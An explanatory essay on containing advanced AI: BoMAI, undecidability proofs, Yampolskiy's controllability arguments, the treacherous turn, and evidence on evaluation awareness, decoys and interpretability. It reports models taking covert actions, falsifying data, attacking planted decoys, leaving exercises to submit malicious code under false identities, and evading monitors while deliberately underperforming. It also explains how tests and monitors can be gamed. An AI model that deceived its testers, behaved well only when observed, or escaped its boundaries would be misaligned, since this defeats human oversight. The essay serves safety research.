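
In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose sealing a person inside the box with the AI, which allows much longer exchanges. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer with no outside connection in a locked room. It displays text on a screen, and a human operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent gets zero reward for every remaining step of the episode, which ends before the door opens.

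BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. It might be able to persuade him to go out and seize a power station on its behalf, but nothing he did outside could increase that reward. If ten steps remained, it could lose up to ten points by sending him out early and would gain nothing. BoMAI is therefore an exception to Bostrom's claim that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gain power outside its box.

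This argument assumes that the agent understands its situation, which it has to learn from experience. Suppose it suspects that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the one the operator types. It might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories of its reward fit all its past experience equally well.

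Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's starting probability by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 1/10, a theory that needs five extra units starts with a 100,000th of the probability it would otherwise have. If the two theories always make the same predictions, the agent's experience never changes the ratio of their probabilities.

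Cohen and colleagues prove that if the penalty is severe enough, the agent will probably settle permanently on theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes.

Both results assume that the truth is among the theories the agent considers, so the agent has to consider an enormous number of theories, including one that simulates the entire world. No real computer could do this. The safety result also assumes that dangerous theories need more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simple learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This is a long way from showing that the assumption holds for a superintelligence.

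The proof also doesn't establish how many episodes it takes for the agent to become safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They acknowledge that this argument is informal. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), repeats the argument and still calls the agent impractical.

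BoMAI is useful only for work that the operator can judge before he leaves the room. He can't test a cancer drug there, so he rewards the agent for a convincing proposal, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could learn from such failures and try again, because an agent with no ambitions outside the room is not trying to cause a disaster. They suggest that after finding a flaw in one proposal, a team could ask the agent for the best case against the next.

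An agent with no goals outside its box is also indifferent to what happens there. If a proposed drug would poison patients ten years later, BoMAI would have no reason to mention it unless the operator was likely to notice and lower the reward. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI might threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left, although he would then get no benefit from the episode.

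### What an AI could learn from inside

Information coming into the box can make each outgoing message more effective. An AI that knows its keeper has a sick child can do more with ten words than one that knows nothing about people. Chalmers therefore wanted to keep information about humans out of his simulated world. He also wanted to avoid quirks that might reveal that the world had been designed, though he expected a superintelligence to find some anyway.

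One of his suggestions was to run the AI's mind separately from the simulated world. An AI that examined its body in that world would find no brain, and might conclude that minds are not physical. It would then find it harder to study and improve its own program.

Hiding the outside world completely from an AI may be impossible if people interact with it at all. Cohen and colleagues say that a sufficiently advanced BoMAI would infer that there is a world outside its room, even though it never observes that world. The operator leaves between episodes, and what he types when he returns may depend on what happened to him outside.

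Questions also carry information. Suppose testers ask an AI to find security flaws in the program behind a shop's website. The code may reveal the company's name, the programming language and roughly how old it is. The request suggests someone wants to know how good the AI is at hacking. Singling out one of about eight billion people takes only 33 bits of information. A few sentences can contain far more, though most of it won't be about the person who wrote them.

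*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that people can't measure how much information they give away in their questions to an AI. One standard measure of the information in a message is the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general method can calculate this length. A superintelligence could estimate it better than people can, so it might find information in a question that the people who wrote it didn't know they had included.

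Developers disclose most information to today's language models during training, before anyone asks a question. The training data covers much of the public internet, including manuals for sandboxing software, research on AI containment, and many examples of people persuading one another. Bostrom's AI had to infer the state of human science from a few facts about chemistry, whereas a modern model is trained on science textbooks. Resetting the model after a conversation erases only what it learned in that conversation.

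Developers could leave some subjects out of the training data. A model that had never read about computer security would probably be worse at breaking out of a sandbox, but it would also be worse at finding security flaws for its developers. It might still infer some of the omitted material from the rest of its training data.

However, the public text used to train a model usually doesn't include a particular laboratory's passwords, network layout or staff schedule. The model can get this information from its instructions, the files its keepers give it and the tools it uses, but the keepers can still restrict all of these.

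## Is containment provably impossible?

If containment were mathematically impossible, better sandboxes and better-trained gatekeepers would achieve little. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. Their 2016 preprint has the same proof but lacks the word "total" and the 2021 version's paragraph about approximate solutions.

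The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. In the paper, "containment" means having a procedure that decides, for any program in any situation, whether running it would harm people, and that blocks the harmful runs while allowing all the others. This is different from keeping an AI in a box.

### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers a, b and c and a whole-number power n greater than 2 such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops when it finds them. It will never stop, because no such numbers exist. This is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Running the program would not have proved it, since a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

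In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. Suppose there were such a procedure, called Halt. We could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would finish if given its own code as input. If Halt returns yes, Contrary runs forever, and if Halt returns no, Contrary stops immediately.

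When Contrary is given its own code, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will finish, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish. People can still work out what many particular programs will do.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

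1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always decides correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running T hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm if T finishes and not otherwise.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If it answers yes, T finishes. If it answers no, T runs forever.
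5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can do that, Harm cannot exist.

For example, HaltHarm might run the search described above and then open a dam's floodgates. To decide whether the valley below was safe, Harm would have to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues justify the third step by saying that T can't hurt anyone because it is isolated from the outside world. So their proof assumes that isolation works.

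They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the procedure Harm, which cannot exist. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and that at least one of the operations available to it harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

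### Refusing whatever nobody can check

The definition requires a control strategy to allow every harmless run. Otherwise, containment would be trivial, because a strategy could prevent all harm by refusing every run.

A more useful strategy might be to simulate a program for an hour and approve it only if it finished within the hour without doing anything on a list of harmful acts. This test would reject HaltHarm with the Fermat search, although that program is harmless. But it would never approve a harmful program, as long as the simulation was accurate and the list was complete.

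The time limit also deals with a difficulty that Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, raises in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. If a containment algorithm went silent, he says, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. Under the one-hour rule, a failure to answer within the hour counts as a refusal.

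Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests are possible, but say that even the best would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That error rate need not leave any chance of disaster, because all the errors could be refusals of harmless programs.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a cautious design that checks an AI's outputs instead of its program. A second program, the judge, replaces any output it rejects with a safe default. If an AI controlled a drug pump, for instance, the judge could replace any dose above 5 millilitres with zero. The AI must always produce its output in finite time, which a step counter can ensure. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is defining the judge. A maximum dose is easy to define, but "advice that will not start a war" is not. They also warn that judging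 single outputs guarantees nothing about an agent that acts repeatedly.

One possible reply is that such caution would sacrifice too much usefulness. "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" says that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, while a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world. A cautious test may well reject most of what people want from a superintelligence, but that is a judgement about usefulness that the theorem does not prove.

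*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) presents the choice as a three-way trade-off. No method of checking highly capable AIs can approve only safe ones, approve every safe one, and work quickly. The one-hour test does not approve every safe program.

### One program or every program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival, objects that developers need to check only the program they have written, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

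Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. If one fixed AI will run whatever code it receives, predicting its behaviour on every input is as hard as predicting what every program will do. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary code, and that a capable AI would have little reason to, because it would choose programs likely to finish and to help with its task.

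The proof also requires a system that can both run any program and do harm when the program finishes. A system can have the first ability without the second. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but no program can make it open a floodgate if nothing connects the two.

Even small programs can be extremely hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", which are simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best one found with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. A group of researchers and amateurs settled the remaining cases in 2024 and confirmed that none runs longer before stopping. So people can sometimes settle hard cases one at a time. But this took decades for machines with only ten rules each, and a modern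 AI is far more complicated.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. They rely on a theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, that no general procedure can decide whether a program's outputs have a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Fox replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that intelligence also depends on speed. People would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had given the same answers but taken a year over each one. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how long it takes, so by itself it can't show that intelligence is undecidable. Fox concludes only that the question remains open.

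### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which nobody can build. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it takes more than 2ⁿ steps without stopping or receiving new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. So there is a procedure that always decides whether a program on a real computer will finish.

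This helps little in practice. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer in this way would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people could in principle check any one finite system. But he argues that an AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might adopt, and a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out a general procedure for that. This objection is weaker against a boxed AI than against an unconfined one. If the AI runs on a computer whose hardware nobody changes, every version of itself it could write is already among the 2ⁿ possible states of that computer's n bits of memory. It could go beyond them only by gaining more hardware, which would mean it had escaped or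 its keepers had upgraded it.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no general procedure can tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Keepers could stop the AI after every change and check it again before letting it continue. He considers this a real option, though it takes time, and warns that there is no general guarantee that the new check will be correct.

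### Cutting the cable

Disconnecting a computer stops every message that would have gone through the cable, harmful or not, so nobody has to predict what the AI would have sent. The paper's definition of containment requires harmless actions to go ahead, so disconnection does not meet it.

Alfonseca and colleagues treat complete isolation as a separate option. They say that putting an AI in a Faraday cage could mean giving up its enormous potential benefits, but they don't claim the cage would fail. In the journal version, they start by supposing that people can contain a superintelligence perfectly and test it there, then ask whether the tests could guarantee that it was safe to release. The theorem is therefore more about releasing an AI than containing it. People who followed Yampolskiy's earlier advice never to release one would not need the Harm procedure.

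A real box may still leak, but whether a metal mesh blocks radio waves depends on physics, not on the halting problem.

The theorem matters more when the AI can send answers out of the box, because its keepers have to decide what to do with them. If the answer is a number or a page of text, they can read all of it, though they may misjudge its effects. If the answer is a program, no general method can determine whether it is safe to run. The keepers could refuse every program they couldn't verify, but they would lose some good ones.

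### Yampolskiy's wider claim

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that no method, including boxing, can fully control advanced AI. He notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs", so his case doesn't rest on theirs alone.

He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
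- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise.

Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives people both complete safety and complete control. A car that obeys every order will obey dangerous ones, and a car that decides everything leaves the passenger with no control. The other two kinds trade some of one for some of the other.

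This trade-off is real but familiar. Pharmacists limit a customer's control when they refuse to fill a dangerous prescription, but few people consider them uncontrollable for that reason.

His formal argument against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", it can't obey without disobeying. A perfectly loyal human assistant couldn't obey that order either. An AI that said the order made no sense and waited for another would pose no danger. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede that the proof also applies to humans, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. They list uncontrollability as proven only "under degenerate conditions".

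Yampolskiy also argues that nobody could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. This is plausible for individual decisions, but the people containing it may not need to predict those. A beginner can't predict a chess program's next move, but if separate software rejects illegal moves, the beginner can be sure the program won't move a rook diagonally. A box is meant to impose similar limits.

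He also cites impossibility results from other fields, such as the result in control theory that some systems have internal states that nobody can work out from outside. These results rule out perfect control of certain systems, but someone would still have to show that a given AI is one of them and that imperfect control of it would be too weak.

Yampolskiy says that the most people can hope for is "safer AI", and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told a contributor to Scientific American that the real world offers "good enough" and "not good enough", but never "perfect". Leike's standard is more useful for making decisions, because reducing the risk of catastrophe from one in ten to one in a million would matter enormously even though some risk would remain. Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved such a reduction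 is possible, but his arguments don't prove that it's impossible.

### A theorem that does not depend on intelligence

Bostrom's argument depends on the AI being much more capable than its keepers, but the undecidability proof applies even to unintelligent programs a few lines long. The proof would still hold if the keepers were far more intelligent than the AI, because no computer can solve the halting problem. Bostrom would then have much less reason to distrust the box.

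Neither argument proves the other's conclusion. The theorem doesn't show that any particular AI could find a flaw in its sandbox or persuade a gatekeeper to release it. If an AI did both, that would show that its box was inadequate, but it wouldn't prove that a perfect test for harm is impossible. Even if keepers adopted the one-hour test, which is compatible with Turing's result, the AI might still talk them into making an exception.

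## Does good behaviour in isolation show that an AI is safe?

Even if a box never leaked, someone would have to decide whether to let the AI out. Bostrom objects to releasing it because it seems cooperative and responsible inside the box. That test can't distinguish a friendly AI, which behaves well because it wants to, from an unfriendly one that behaves well so that people will release it. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes Bostrom's description of behaving nicely in the box as "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike".

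Employers face a mild version of this problem when they hire someone for a three-month trial. Honest and dishonest employees both arrive on time during the trial, so employers can learn little about a new hire's honesty from their punctuality.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI behaving well while weak or watched, then acting on different goals once it is strong enough. In the simplest version:

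1. The AI has a goal that its makers would not accept.
2. It realises that they would change it or switch it off if they knew.
3. It behaves as they want, and its good record earns it release, more computing power or more responsibility.
4. It becomes strong enough that nobody can stop it.
5. It stops pretending and pursues its own goal.

An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might give doctors excellent advice for two years so that hospitals would pay to run it on more computers, which it could then use to calculate more digits. The advice would not reveal that goal.

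A treacherous turn doesn't always require pretence. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* points out that a weak agent may cooperate because it gains from trade, and lose that reason once it can take what it wants by force. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Much later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. Even a perfect reading of its mind during testing would have found no plan to deceive anyone, because the AI had not yet thought of the electrodes.

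This objection would hold even if Bostrom were wrong that a boxed AI could send signals out by radio or talk its keepers into releasing it. Suppose an AI spends ten years in a perfect box without sending out one unauthorised bit. If its keepers then release it because of its good record, the box has only delayed the AI's turn against them.

Leaks also matter more if no test can show that an AI is safe. The box must then hold indefinitely, rather than for, say, a month of testing, unless the keepers release the AI without knowing whether it is safe.

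### How much a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a test result should change someone's mind. After a system passes a test, the odds that it is deceptive are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

(chance that a deceptive system passes) ÷ (chance that a safe system passes)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive. If deceptive and safe systems pass offline tests equally often, passing is no evidence either way, so the chance is still 10% after a thousand passes.

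Now suppose that safe systems always pass, but deceptive ones fail 20% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds of deception by 0.8. Five independent passes multiply them by 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the odds fall to about 1 to 27 and the chance of deception to about 3.5%. Thirty-one passes would cut the odds to about a thousandth of their starting value.

Repeated passes by one system are not independent, because whatever helped it pass the first test will probably help with the next. Suppose that half of deceptive systems recognise every test and always pass, while the other half pass only 60% of the time. A deceptive system chosen at random has an 80% chance of passing one test. If safe systems always pass, five passes multiply the odds that a system is deceptive by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.54, and no number of passes can bring those odds below half their starting value. After five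 tests, about 93% of the deceptive systems that are still passing are ones that this kind of test will never catch. Testers would learn more from a different kind of test than from a sixth of the same kind.

Passing a test can even be slight evidence that a system is deceptive. Suppose safe systems pass 95% of the time because they sometimes make honest mistakes, while deceptive ones are more careful and pass 99% of the time. Each pass then raises the odds of deception by about 4%.

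Danaher objected that, on Bostrom's reasoning, good behaviour is never evidence of safety, so no amount of observation could rule out a treacherous turn, and people might already have built a dangerous AI that is hiding its abilities. The calculation supports part of this objection, because a test with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds of deception. But it doesn't show that deception is likely. Someone who has good reason, independent of the test, to think the odds are one in a million, perhaps because the system is too simple to plan anything, can still think so after an uninformative test.

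### The organisms that played dead

Something like a treacherous turn has happened in a system with no intelligence. Muehlhauser retells an account of an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

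Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. He replaced them with random inputs like those in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but to do so only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards.

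Ofria's test deleted the organisms that revealed their speed, so the ones that concealed it multiplied, without any planning on their part. AI developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a test may create similar selection pressure, whether or not the model understands what a test is. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting fast organisms there. Developers can also monitor an AI after release, but this helps only if they can still switch it off.

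### Can current systems recognise a test?

An AI willing to behave well until it is certain of success does not need to recognise tests, but one that misbehaves whenever it thinks it can get away with it must be able to tell when it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and researchers have measured it in several ways.

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores across nine leading models reached 0.83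 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model was still worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues ran their own version with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Smaller open models are weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on chat transcripts from Needham's collection, and only 24 beat chance.

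These scores show how well models can spot a test when asked to look for one, not how often they notice one unprompted. To measure unprompted noticing, developers read the reasoning that many models write before answering and count how often it mentions being tested. Li and colleagues report that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on a related model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. The model mentioned being tested so often that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real case.

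A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of mentions is harder to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anyone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

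### From recognising a test to behaving differently

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, distinguishes "metagaming" from "oversight gaming". Metagaming is any reasoning about how people will grade or monitor the model, as when a student wonders what the examiner wants. Oversight gaming is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test, as when a driver slows down only for speed cameras.

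The best evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers alter the model's reasoning and observe what it does next. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Donnelly and colleagues report that when the researchers added or removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions changed. Models that recognised a test took fewer covert actions, so the measured improvement probably overstated how well they would behave elsewhere.

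Other experiments have found weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which voiced awareness had little influence on what models did. It cites another that compared how readily 25 models complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they did not. Only five showed a difference of more than one percentage point.

Nayan and colleagues gave one small model 2,587 pairs of matching requests, one described as real and the other as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the time in the real version and 10.7% in the hypothetical one. Clear compliance barely changed, and most of the difference was in ambiguous answers. Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response cut average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling it that the situation was real cut compliance to 12.2%. Models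 that simply behaved well for graders and badly otherwise should not have become more careful when told that the situation was real.

Nayan and colleagues also checked whether their measures of awareness were correlated. Of 15 correlations, only one was statistically significant, a strong one between how well models recognised tests and how well they resisted this kind of framing. They conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in real use. But most of these results come from models much weaker than the ones people worry about, and an AI carrying out a treacherous turn would be an extreme case of recognising a test and behaving differently because of it.

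Stronger models are now aware of being tested often enough to make good results hard to interpret. Apollo tested Astra for three days in six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. In one, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. On Apollo's view, the ratio in the earlier calculation might be close to 1.

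### Are offline tests easier to recognise?

An AI that can't reach the internet has one more clue that it may be in a test. The less often the AI would be offline in real use, the stronger the clue. Suppose 90% of tests and 30% of real jobs have no connection. Finding itself offline should then triple the AI's estimated odds of being in a test, which would raise a 50% chance to 75%. If customers also ran the AI offline 90% of the time, being offline shouldn't change its estimate.

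Current tests have more obvious giveaways. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file named solution.py, and an internet connection would not have disguised these clues.

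Williams and colleagues then tried a more realistic method. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut them off partway, and had the new model write the next reply. On three measures of awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The new model was not serving a live user, so a test can be isolated and still look real.

A realistic test is easy to build when the model only has to write text. An agent may send hundreds of commands to other programs, and each needs a believable response. Williams and colleagues point out that testers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it could do the damage they are trying to predict. The researchers instead used a second AI to imitate the responses. When a judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it mistakenly picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close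 to the 50% expected from guessing, after the imitating AI was given the original transcript, a copy of the code, records of past responses and read access to some network services.

More capable models may be harder to fool. When OpenAI tested Astra this way, the judge picked the imitation 42.6% of the time. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

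None of these experiments ran the same test with and without a connection, so they don't show the effect of being offline by itself. They do suggest that being offline matters less than whether the task looks real and the surroundings respond as they should.

Even a perfect simulation would reveal only the behaviour that its situations prompt. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. Misbehaviour by an AI waiting for a chance to seize power could be even rarer, because conversations with earlier models might contain no such chance.

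### Tripwires and decoys

An ordinary test gives a deceptive AI no reason to misbehave. According to *Superintelligence 13*, developers might combine tripwires with "honey pots", which are bait that tempts an undesirable AI to reveal itself. An AI that has been behaving well in order to escape should be tempted by an apparent way out. If deceptive systems take the bait 60% of the time and safe ones never do, ignoring it lowers the odds that an AI is deceptive by 60%.

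OpenAI built a decoy of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in. It chose very hard hacking exercises that require an AI to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and planted a second copy of the text in a nearby system outside the exercise. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the intended exercise in 1.3% of runs.

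The test gives strong evidence that Sol would break into systems outside its task, and weaker evidence that Astra would not. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys made to resemble those in this test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It also warns that Astra's rate of zero does not show that it would respect every boundary, because the test covered only two planted systems in unusual circumstances.

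Tests by the UK AI Security Institute support that warning. The Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, though another AI was simulating the whole network. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some, it created false identities and made useful contributions to an imaginary software project to build trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra went outside the exercise in only 2 of 500 runs.

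Even these results are ambiguous, because Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the network was simulated, it might behave better on a real one. But a model can be wrong about this, as Anthropic's models were in 2026 when they discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real. An AI that will attack anything it thinks is simulated is dangerous if it makes such mistakes.

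Decoys also become less effective over time, because developers publish descriptions of their tests and later models may learn from them. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on information about how tests work can behave more safely in those tests without mentioning that they recognise the tests. A superintelligence might also assume that any easy exit was a decoy and wait for one that its keepers couldn't have faked. This suspicion would still give the keepers some protection, since it may lead the AI to pass up a real exit.

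### Reading what the AI is thinking

If testers can't tell safe systems from deceptive ones by their behaviour, they might be able to by examining the systems' internal activity. Bostrom doubted this would be reliable, because an AI that expected people to inspect its thoughts could learn to hide them. But hiding a plan while still using it may be difficult, particularly for a system that has only just become able to deceive.

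A model's written reasoning is the easiest thing to inspect, but OpenAI reports that Astra's is less informative than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it. It could also do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside text about something else, so harder tasks probably still leave a readable trace. In most of these tests, people asked the model to evade monitoring, so the results do not show that it would choose to do so unasked.

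Researchers can also look for patterns in the numbers a model calculates as it works. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple detectors could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a detector may separate the prompts by their format. To check whether it can detect that a model has recognised a test, researchers need a case where they already know whether the model recognised it.

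Donnelly and colleagues created such cases using Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI systems that add the symbol "§" to their answers when they think they are being tested. They then trained it to stop mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning. They used the symbol to label whether the model believed it was being tested when it gave each answer. None of the three families of detection methods they tried could reliably predict this label from the model's internal activity.

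The researchers think real cases would be harder, because their model relied on obvious cues. It used the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to one set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5.0% of its answers to a standard set of harmful requests. However, they prepared the detectors on the original model, before the extra training, which may have changed how the model represents a test. A developer could avoid this problem by preparing its detectors on the model it wants to check.

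Another approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, instead of detecting it. Researchers have found patterns linked to evaluation awareness and weakened them while the model runs, to make it act more as it would in real use. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which this changed safety-related behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues note that in one of them the size and direction of the change varied between models. These methods can improve a test, but they can't yet guarantee that a model that passes isn't pretending.

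### Catching clumsy deceivers

A more optimistic reply is that deception takes skill, so the first AIs to try it will do it badly. Developers would catch them, learn what deception looks like, and be ready for better deceivers. Bostrom allows that an AI might reveal its intentions until it first realises that it should hide them, a moment he calls "the conception of deception".

The evidence so far fits the first half of this reply. Sol attacked decoys in more than half of its runs, and falsified data often enough for Apollo to notice within days. Models have repeatedly written that they suspect they are being tested, which a skilled deceiver would avoid doing. But in most of these cases the model seems to have been trying to finish the task by any available means, not following a long-term plan to win people's trust. Developers have therefore had more practice at catching reckless systems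 than systems that patiently build trust.

How much a test for deception reduces risk depends partly on what developers do with the systems it catches. Imagine 100 systems, ten of them deceptive, and a test that catches the eight clumsiest deceivers. If the developers discard those eight, two deceptive systems remain among 92, and the risk of picking one at random falls from 10% to about 2%. If they instead retrain the eight until they pass, the retraining may remove the deception or teach the systems to deceive better. In the worst case, ten of the 100 systems are still deceptive and the test can no longer catch any of them.

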